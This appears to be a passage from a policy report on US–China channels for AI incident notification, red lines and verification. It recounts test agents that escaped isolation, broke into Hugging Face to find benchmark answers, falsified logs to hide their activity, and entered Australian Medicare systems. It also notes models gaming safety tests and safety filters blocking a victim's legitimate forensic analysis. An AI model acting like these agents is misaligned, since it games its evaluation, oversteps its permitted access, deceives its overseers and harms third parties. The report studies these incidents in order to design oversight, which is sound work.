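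According to the Asia Society paper, the people in both governments who know how to evaluate models often have no authority over them, while the agencies with authority cannot evaluate them. CAISI, for example, can evaluate models, but all its arrangements with companies are voluntary, and in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new leader four days into the job because he had once worked at Anthropic. China has no single body with a clear mandate to assess the risks of frontier models. Scott Bessent, who leads on AI with China, has a small staff at the Treasury, which does not usually deal with AI, and his Chinese counterpart also works on trade, so neither office is a natural place to report an emergency such as a runaway agent.

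The 2024 Geneva talks are a warning about getting the mix of diplomats and technical experts wrong. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and China's foreign ministry led for Beijing, with support from the CAC and other agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts. A reporting channel needs the same pairing, with engineers to judge whether a list of network addresses is alarming and diplomats who can reach a minister at any hour if it is.

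Triolo also expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson adds that if an incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the leaders of both countries should learn of it quickly. The two governments would therefore need to agree in advance on a short list of events that the officer on duty can report directly to the leaders.

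Elmgren and Koh would make the channel civilian, because political disputes often shut down military contacts first. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI incidents, since automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. It also describes an attack on a nuclear command network that would leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival ordered it. The two governments probably need both channels, because a civilian office that exchanges written messages is far too slow for such an attack and a military hotline is the wrong place to discuss a leaked password. In September they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported.

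### What would the message say, and what would follow?

The 1986 Convention lists what a nuclear notice must contain, and most of its items have an equivalent for AI.

| Nuclear accident notice | Equivalent for an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Time, exact location and nature of the accident | When the activity began, and which networks and countries it reached |
| Facility or activity involved | The developer, the general type of system and whether it is still running |
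| Assumed or established cause, and foreseeable development | What task the system was doing, whether any person ordered the intrusion, and whether copies remain at large |
| General characteristics of the release | Network addresses, accounts, credentials and software that the system used |
| Protective measures taken or planned | What the developer has shut down, and what the victim should revoke or disconnect |

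A first notice would leave several lines blank. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends the way OpenAI's public account changed over several weeks in the summer of 2026, because an organisation learns more as it investigates. He objects to changing a claim silently and recommends dated corrections. These corrections matter even more between rival governments, because an unexplained change would suggest that the earlier account was a lie. Each notice should have a number, and each update should say which earlier statement it replaces.

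The receiving side would confirm that the message had arrived, tell the affected operators and ask questions. Both sides would keep their logs and meet after the emergency to review what had happened. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue with four functions: shared definitions, routine exchanges of information, notification procedures and these reviews.

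Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting but says China would not accept being fitted into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A reporting form that the United States drafted alone would probably fail for that reason, even if China had no objection to its contents.

### If the agents had broken into a Chinese company

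The largest AI incident with a detailed public record was the breach in July 2026 of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used an unauthorised message board, and that some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". VOA, citing Reuters, adds that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

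Everyone involved was in the United States or worked for companies based there, so no government had to explain itself to another. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, security expert Schneier (2026) thought the incident would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing. An American company's model could just as plausibly attack a Chinese platform, since the country hosting test answers makes no difference to an agent looking for them. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese platform and everything else had happened on the same dates.

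| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a channel could have carried |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack | Nothing, because OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | The victim announces an intrusion by AI agents but cannot say whose | Beijing asks whether any American company recognises the activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | Washington sends a first notice |
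| 27 July | The victim publishes a technical reconstruction | The two sides compare logs |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports | Both sides review the case and close it |

A Chinese platform in Hugging Face's position would have discovered the break-in between 13 and 16 July. Whether it had to report within four hours would depend on the incident's grade. The company's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, which might fall below the Chinese threshold. The CAC would surely still be interested in an intrusion that an AI system carried out from beginning to end.

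At that point Beijing would have known that agents were responsible but not whose they were. Hugging Face could not say which language model was behind the attack, or even whether the attackers had used a commercial service or an open-weight model, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Chinese investigators would have found a sophisticated intrusion with traces that might lead to American servers. They would very likely have suspected the NSA, which China's security ministry regularly accuses of hacking Chinese institutions. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, thinks it unclear how either government could assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

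OpenAI learned almost by accident that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company, after an internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. In the week after the attack ended, the American government had nothing to report, so it could not have reassured anyone. A channel that carries only notices would have carried none that week.

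A channel that also let each side ask questions would have been more useful. On 14 or 15 July the CAC could have sent CAISI the addresses and account names the attackers had used, and CAISI could have asked the leading developers to search their records for them. OpenAI would have had a good chance of finding a match several days sooner. None of the published proposals gives this function much attention, though Elmgren and Koh's plan for information sharing would allow it. Being able to ask questions would also help Beijing when Chinese agents were the suspects.

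American law would have been the weak point after 20 July. California's law would have given OpenAI until 4 August to report, and the company could have argued that the law did not apply, since nobody was hurt and the behaviour arose in a test of hacking. New York's 72-hour rule would have set a deadline of 23 July, had it been in force and had the event qualified. The US government would then have had to decide what to tell China, which might have taken longer than either reporting period.

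The first notice could have said that an American company's agents had carried out the intrusion during an internal test and that the company had moved to contain them. It could also have listed the credentials to cancel. It could not have said much about the data. When OpenAI first acknowledged its role, it did not say what the agents had accessed or how long they had been inside before anyone noticed, The Record reported.

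Beijing might well have dismissed the explanation that the software was looking for exam answers as a feeble excuse. The best evidence for it was in the victim's logs, which Chinese investigators would have held. They would have seen which datasets the agents opened. In the real case, the names of the five datasets suggested that they held test problems and solutions. OpenAI could have added its own records. METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis would also have helped, although OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes.

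The victim would also have needed help quickly. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading American models, but their safety filters blocked the work. According to Roytburg, the company's chief executive told the UN Security Council that his team had turned to a Chinese open model. A Chinese company would already have had such a model, but an American company attacked by a Chinese agent might not. A government could use the channel to ask its own country's developers to lift such blocks for the victim.

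### The warning nobody passed on

The behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

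In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models also entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident became public only after the Hugging Face affair.

The Medicare case was minor by the standards of ordinary hacking, and a rule requiring reports only after serious harm would not have covered it. But the victim was a foreign government's health system, and a prompt notice to Canberra in June would have told at least one other government that OpenAI's agents could get out. Australian officials might have asked what else the agents had touched, and that question might have led OpenAI to check its other test environments and find the problem before July. OpenAI might still have failed to catch it, given how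 many internal warnings it had missed.

Late notice also makes it harder for the victim to check for itself a claim that nobody's records were touched. The longer the delay, the more likely it is that the organisation has deleted its old logs, and staff who did not know about an intrusion had no reason to save the evidence. The delay caused embarrassment with Australia, an American ally. With China, the same delay would have left Beijing to choose between taking an American company's word and assuming the worst.

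### Lines that nobody answered

Washington and Beijing already have hotlines, but their record is poor. Elmgren and Koh write that American calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. The Defense Telephone Link, a military line set up later, went unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China's defence ministry said it had declined a call about the balloon because Washington had not created the right atmosphere. The military line would also be of little use for AI because a call requires 48 hours' notice.

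American and Soviet leaders made better use of their hotline. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, traces its creation in 1963 to the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet embassy in Washington still sent urgent messages by telegraph runner. Leaders later used it during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Part of the difference is technical. A senior person has to pick up a telephone call, and in Beijing that is a political decision officials hesitate to make before the leadership has settled its position. The 1963 line carried written text, and so did the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988. Staff there work around the clock and exchange messages in fixed formats, mostly routine notices about missile launches and inspections. Receiving such a message commits nobody to anything. An AI channel should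 work the same way and acknowledge each message automatically, so that no official has to decide whether to answer.

The centres also show that a channel cannot undo harm already done. In 2013 the two countries extended them to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but hackers had already stolen and leaked the Democratic Party's emails.

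Routine use appears to keep such arrangements alive. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required American and Soviet warships and aircraft to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other. The two navies also met every year, without publicity, to review the incidents one by one, and they kept meeting when other contacts froze after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, makes the same case for AI in its full title, which says that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking".

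Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue on the closest US–China equivalent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Its record is mixed, because China cancelled its meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until 2024. Chinese officers have also long complained that safety arrangements at sea make it easier for the United States to patrol near China's coast. This complaint applies poorly to AI, because either country's companies could cause an accident and neither country gains from making it safer for an AI agent to escape.

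China can be willing to share information when doing so suits it. In September 2024, for example, it told the United States in advance that it would test an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. Weekly test messages and a monthly list of minor incidents, even an empty one, would help make using the AI channel routine.

### Why a government might not send the notice

The first difficulty is that reporting an incident looks like admitting guilt. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and any company lawyer would consider the risk of such charges before letting a report go to Beijing. Under international law, a private company's conduct does not usually count as an act of its state, but a Chinese official might not see much difference between the US government and a company that works for the Pentagon.

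The two governments could agree that sending a notice is not an admission of liability and that neither will publish one without the other's consent. The United States already protects pilots from most penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes, and it gets a great deal of safety information in return. Beijing might promise confidentiality and then leak a useful notice anyway, but Washington would stop sending notices after one or two leaks.

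Notices also reveal the sender's weaknesses. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the breach was mainly the work of a highly capable research model that the company had never released. A notice to Beijing in July would have disclosed that such a model existed, that it could break into well-defended companies and that OpenAI had struggled to contain it. It might also have pointed to unpatched software flaws. A sender can leave most of this out, because a victim needs to know which credentials to revoke and whether the attack is over, but not the model's name or training method. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Requiring less information in each notice would leave them less to protect.

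The most troubling possibility is that a government that had ordered an attack could send a notice blaming a runaway agent. Suppose that out of 100 serious intrusions between the two countries, 20 are deliberate and 80 are accidents, and that the responsible side sends a notice in 72 of the accidents. If every deliberate attacker also sends a false notice, 20 of the 92 notices, or 22 per cent, are false. Receiving a notice would then leave a government no better informed, since 20 per cent of all intrusions are deliberate.

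A notice becomes credible if sending a false one would make the attacker give up something valuable. Spies who want to stay in a network would lose their access if they listed every account and entry point they had used. If only two of the 20 attackers would accept that loss, two of the 74 notices would be false, or about 3 per cent. The form should therefore ask for the details an intruder would most want to keep secret. This does much less against sabotage, because an attacker who has already caused the blackout loses nothing by describing how.

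In the same example, 26 intrusions go unreported, and 18 of them are deliberate. Once a channel works well, silence becomes suspicious. That would put useful pressure on both governments to report, but it would be dangerous in the first week, when an innocent government may be silent because its company does not yet understand what its agents did. OpenAI took seven days after the attack ended to understand this. Officials on both sides should agree beforehand how long to wait before treating silence as suspicious.

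No inspector would check any of this. As Lonergan notes, the September arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and a government that hid an incident would get away with it unless the victim traced the intruder. The nuclear convention has the same gap. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, near Russia's Mayak nuclear plant. Russia, a party to the convention, has never accepted that the cloud came from there.

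## What could joint red lines say, and how would they be checked?

A red line is a promise made in advance that something will not happen, unlike an incident notice, which goes out after something has gone wrong. Donald Trump has announced that he and Xi Jinping will make some red lines. On 20 November 2026, the day after they met in Shenzhen, he told reporters at the White House that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to an NPR report carried by the radio station WGCU.

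### What are the "joint guardrails"?

Trump did not say what the guardrails would cover, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. In an NBC interview about the visit, he said he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, which credits Reuters.

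The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. No Chinese official seems to have repeated the word "guardrails", however, and Chinese diplomats have disliked it before. In March 2023 Qin Gang, then foreign minister, complained that when Washington spoke of guardrails it meant that China should not respond to attacks. He was talking about relations in general, but a joint text on AI would probably still need another word.

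By early December neither government had published anything more. Even modest documents take the two governments a long time. After Xi's September visit, Beijing said the two armed forces were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents, though they have had an agreement on that subject since 1998. They were still working on the memorandum in November, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

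Trump's view is unclear. On the eve of Xi's visit he expected no moves towards guardrails, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful", VOA reported. These positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies but is willing to make a deal with Xi personally. Such a deal might not outlast his presidency, which ends in January 2029.

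The most useful Chinese hint is a 1 October commentary, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026). It suggests that the new dialogue could build agreement on where people may apply AI, keeping systems safe and controllable, preventing malicious use and handling sudden dangers. A commentary is not government policy, but this list notably omits any limit on how capable a model may become.

### Lines on use, behaviour and capability

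People use "red line" for three kinds of promise. The drafts below are invented examples of how each could be worded so that officials could apply it.

| Kind | Draft | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Neither government will let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. | Armed forces |
| Behaviour | No developer will release an agent that, after an instruction not to, copies itself beyond its assigned computers in more than 1 in 1,000 runs of an agreed test. | Developers |
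| Capability | No developer will offer or publish a model that completes an agreed simulated attack on an industrial plant in more than 1 in 10 attempts, until a national testing body has confirmed stated safeguards. | Developers and testing bodies |

The red line on use is the easiest to write because each government commands its own missile crews and nobody has to measure anything about the software. The draft is close to the existing Lima pledge and shares its main weakness, which is that outsiders cannot see who made a decision.

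A line on behaviour needs more careful wording. Programmers routinely tell agents to start further copies of themselves to share a job, so a ban on all copying would outlaw ordinary work. The draft therefore draws the line at the set of computers assigned to the agent, which an engineer can check. It also sets a maximum failure rate, because no test can prove that something never happens. If a model stays within bounds in all of 200 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. Testers would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which is practical for software that runs by itself. But a model that recognises the test could pass all 3,000 runs and misbehave afterwards, so the text would also have to treat any real escape as a breach, whatever the model's test results.

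Red lines on capability apply earliest, before anyone has misused a model or the model has done anything wrong. They are also the hardest to keep up to date. A model's score on a simulated attack depends on the tools testers give it, and a skill that counts as an attack in one test is used for maintenance in a real plant.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided such scores and used the amount of training computation instead. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A developer can count operations easily and knows the total before anyone tests the model. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the threshold was set could be matched 27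 months later with 10²⁵. The later model would be no less dangerous, but it would fall below California's threshold and only just reach the European one.

### What scientists have already drafted

The best-known list of red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series convened by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on five:

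- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
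- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Most of these are lines on capability, since they concern what a system is "able" to do. That caused trouble nine months later, when Pan and colleagues announced that two open-weight models had passed the self-replication line. The researchers had ordered the copying themselves, so it is debatable whether "explicit human approval" was missing. If the line was crossed, nothing happened as a result, and the models stayed available for anyone to download.

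In Venice in September 2024, participants in the same series turned from what to forbid to who should enforce it. They wanted developers to show regulators that their systems would not cross red lines, and states to agree on emergency preparations. In Shanghai in July 2025, they revised the lines, writing that these should focus on a system's behaviour and take into account both what it can do and how inclined it is to do it. They also proposed an international body to agree on tests and on ways of demonstrating compliance, and suggested that countries could eventually make access to their markets depend on compliance. The Shanghai version is the better model for a government text, because under it an agent would not automatically cross the line by copying itself on a laboratory's orders.

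The signatories include some of the most respected computer scientists in both countries, and several have advised their governments. They all signed as individuals, and no government has adopted any of the three statements.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was a much broader appeal. The Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, backed by more than 200 prominent signatories and over 70 organisations. The signatories included other Nobel laureates, former heads of state, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic who signed as individuals. They asked governments to reach an international agreement, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left governments to choose the red lines, which made the call easier to sign but gave officials little to negotiate over.

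Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. With less than a month left, there is no such agreement and no negotiation that could produce one in time. The call helped make "red lines" a familiar phrase among diplomats, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the summer's incidents.

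British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. The compact's core principle is that humans always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was expected to propose international technical standards before the Miami summit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Those standards could matter more to Washington and Beijing than the compact, since they might provide a neutral test that neither had written.

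### What companies have promised

Companies have promised more than either government has. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta signed, and so did one Chinese company, Zhipu, now called Z.AI. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments through an industry alliance. These covered testing, data security and transparency, but included no comparable promise to stop developing or deploying a model.

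OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, is an example of how a company sets thresholds. OpenAI tracks a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. But OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This incentive to match less careful rivals is probably the best argument for a joint line, since a company has less reason to relax its rules if its rivals have the same ones.

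The closest Chinese counterpart is the set of yellow and red lines that Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. The laboratory cannot impose them on DeepSeek or Moonshot, just as OpenAI's framework does not apply to Meta.

Six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), they have since made specific commitments to hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the controls are meant to stop models from unexpectedly gaining access to digital systems.

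That is effectively a line on behaviour, and China has begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety that should deal with much the same problem. If Trump's negotiators want a concrete proposal for Beijing, comparing the two drafts in early 2027 would be a sensible start. Chinese officials may not welcome an American document that Nvidia and SpaceX helped to write, but they could still compare it with their own.

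### How could each side check?

David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, said in September that the United States could not verify a Chinese promise on AI. Verification researchers mostly agree that this is true today but are more hopeful about the future. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI by six largely independent routes. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so it would not help much against a small agent on a rented server.

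The simplest method is for each government to declare to the other which large models its companies are training, which tests those models have passed and what safeguards are in place. A declaration would not reveal a violation by itself, but it would give the other side a claim to test. For example, in 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. International inspectors analysed samples and found signs that it had extracted plutonium several times. Declarations about AI would also reveal companies' plans and the timing of their releases, which are valuable to a competitor. As of 2026, Washington and Beijing exchange no such declarations, although China already requires companies to file details of public-facing services with its regulator and California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.

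Both countries have national bodies that test AI models, and these tests are best suited to red lines on how models behave. Testers can check whether a released model does what its developer claims, and if the weights are open, the other country's testers can repeat the work. They cannot test a model they do not know about, and testing a closed model reveals how good it is and sometimes how to get more out of it. The American body is small for the task. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

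Inspectors in a data centre could count the chips, measure electricity use and see how the machines are connected, then work out the largest model the site could train in a given time. Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a company uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps a third of that in practice. Finishing such a run in three months would take about 39,000 chips and more than 50 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide. Over a full year, about 9,500 chips would be enough, and with newer chips the company would need fewer in either case.

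But counting chips does not show what they are computing. The same chips could be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Closer inspection would face the transparency–security trade-off, because it would also expose trade secrets and perhaps military work. Neither government lets the other's inspectors into its data centres, and there is no sign that either is considering it.

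Records kept by the chips themselves might ease that trade-off. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a scheme in which each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The owner separately gives inspectors a record of its training runs. Inspectors then pick chips at random and check that each stored fingerprint belongs to a run on the record. If a company diverted 5 per cent of its chips to a secret run, a random sample of only 60 chips would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors would learn which runs took place and how large they were, but less about the models than if they read the code.

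No government uses such records in 2026. The closest existing technology estimates where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a hundredth of a second means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

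Beijing is suspicious of the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied it. China would also see American chip tracking as part of the effort to keep advanced chips out of the country. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China also increasingly makes its own chips, and Americans would have no more reason to trust records from those chips than Beijing has to trust records from Nvidia's. A workable design would need hardware that both sides had helped to build or could take apart.

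Whistleblowers can reveal things that monitoring equipment cannot detect, such as a falsified test result or an order to keep a project off the books. Companies do not choose what whistleblowers disclose, and whistleblowers often face retaliation. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Russia had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, and the authorities arrested him. California now protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers to the authorities. The law does not protect an engineer who reports to Beijing, and a Chinese engineer who told Washington would risk an espionage charge. Whistleblower protections could help verify a joint red line only if each country let staff report to a body they both accepted, and neither has proposed one.

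Both countries can already monitor each other through their intelligence services, which requires no agreement. Satellites can find large data centres, and spies may find hidden projects. The country being watched discloses nothing voluntarily, but a country that accuses the other of a violation may have to reveal how it knows. This method has a respectable record, but it is slow. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989. Model weights would be harder to find than a radar, which takes years to build and stands in the open, because they fit on a few disks.

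### Would a red line bind anyone?

Sceptics have three objections, and the history of the existing texts supports all of them to some extent.

Vague red lines don't constrain governments, because each can claim to comply. In 2021 UNESCO's members, including China, accepted a recommendation that states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It had no visible effect on how Chinese police use face recognition, and since the text does not define "mass surveillance", China can say that it complies. The word "unduly" in the 2024 Beijing list would cause the same problem. A trading agent that doubles its owner's share of a market has increased its influence, and two governments could argue for years about whether it did so unduly.

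Precise red lines go out of date quickly. As methods improve, a threshold based on computation stops matching the same level of capability, and some tests that were hard in April were easy by the autumn. Lists of dangers go out of date too. None of the five red lines of 2024 covers a model that finds weaknesses in the mathematics protecting bank transfers. Folha de Pernambuco reports that when officials met the six American companies to discuss the accord, they also had to repeat an assessment that recent AI discoveries bearing on encryption posed no immediate and widespread threat.

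Treaties have dealt with this by keeping the promise short and putting the details in a list that members can revise. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, and separate schedules name the substances that inspectors watch most closely. After the Novichok attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members added the Novichok family of agents to the schedules in November 2019, effective the following June. Two years is quick for diplomacy but much too slow for AI, so a joint AI text would need testing bodies that could revise the scores every few months without the two presidents' approval.

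Neither government will agree to slow AI development. The dialogue that Scott Bessent described in November contains no commitment to do so, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and China's foreign ministry has dismissed much of the case for a slowdown as fearmongering. Some proposed red lines would stop development outright. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to be fatal, published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a threshold developers had passed years before. Neither government is likely to discuss that draft.

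### Can a line require safeguards without setting a pace?

The usual reply is that a red line need not limit the pace of development. A country can license as many nuclear reactors as it likes and still require a containment building around each. Under the capability draft above, a company could train any model it wanted, but would have to apply stated safeguards once a model passed the agreed score. Burnham's four proposed safeguards don't limit the pace either. They are the ability of humans to intervene, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and benefits for the public. IBTimes UK reports that Dario Amodei's principles for American legislation do include measures to manage the pace of development. A joint text could leave those out.

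This reply is convincing as long as the safeguards exist. Companies know how to guard weights, filter requests for help with a virus and cut off an agent's access to the internet, even if they do it imperfectly. But AISI wrote to Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If a line requires safeguards that nobody has yet invented, a company that reaches it has to stop and wait for them. During the drafting, Chinese and American officials would each ask whose companies were going to reach the line first.

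At present, a red line would probably constrain American companies first. Beijing might like one that held back OpenAI and Anthropic while Chinese developers caught up, and Washington would refuse it for that reason. The two governments could avoid this dispute for a while by requiring only measures that already work, such as secure storage of weights, testing by a national body and a proven way to shut down an agent. Companies in both countries could meet those requirements without falling behind. Such a line would do less to limit the risks from the most capable future systems, where AISI's doubts are strongest.

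## Which proposals have backing in both capitals?

A few offices in each capital could carry out or block any of the six proposals. In Washington, the Treasury runs the talks, but the Commerce Department employs the people who test AI models, and the Pentagon commands the weapons and many of the hackers. In Beijing, Xi Jinping has endorsed talking about AI risks in general terms, and most officials below him have gone no further.

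### Who decides in Washington

Scott Bessent has described American aims more fully than anyone else. After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in September, he asked for a notification mechanism for national security incidents and "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. But his support depends on the United States being ahead. In May he said he did not think there would be talks on AI if China were in the lead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models, Bessent Says*. In September he warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race. On his account, American interest in talks would end if Chinese developers caught up, even though their systems would then be more dangerous.

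The Treasury is also better prepared to discuss criminal attacks on banks than pathogens or nuclear command, which are unfamiliar to its staff. Bessent said in May that the department was working with the eleven largest American banks to repair weaknesses in their systems.

In the week before Xi's visit, Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and top officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" that same week, but two months later he announced joint guardrails. He could easily reverse himself again, so his remarks are weaker evidence of American policy than Bessent's prepared speech.

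WGCU reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, that Bessent is more hawkish, and that Trump has acknowledged both views. Lutnick's department includes both CAISI's testers and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which restricts chip exports. A Chinese laboratory that compared test results with CAISI would deal with the same department that decides whether it may buy chips.

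The Defense Department seems to have said nothing in public about the AI dialogue. It would have to carry out any pledge on human control in war, and its National Security Agency would have to obey any limit on hacking into Chinese power grids. Bessent cannot make either promise on the department's behalf.

Congress has been more outspoken. On 18 September three House members led a group of 26 Democrats in urging AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Days later 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety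 pact with China*, 2026).

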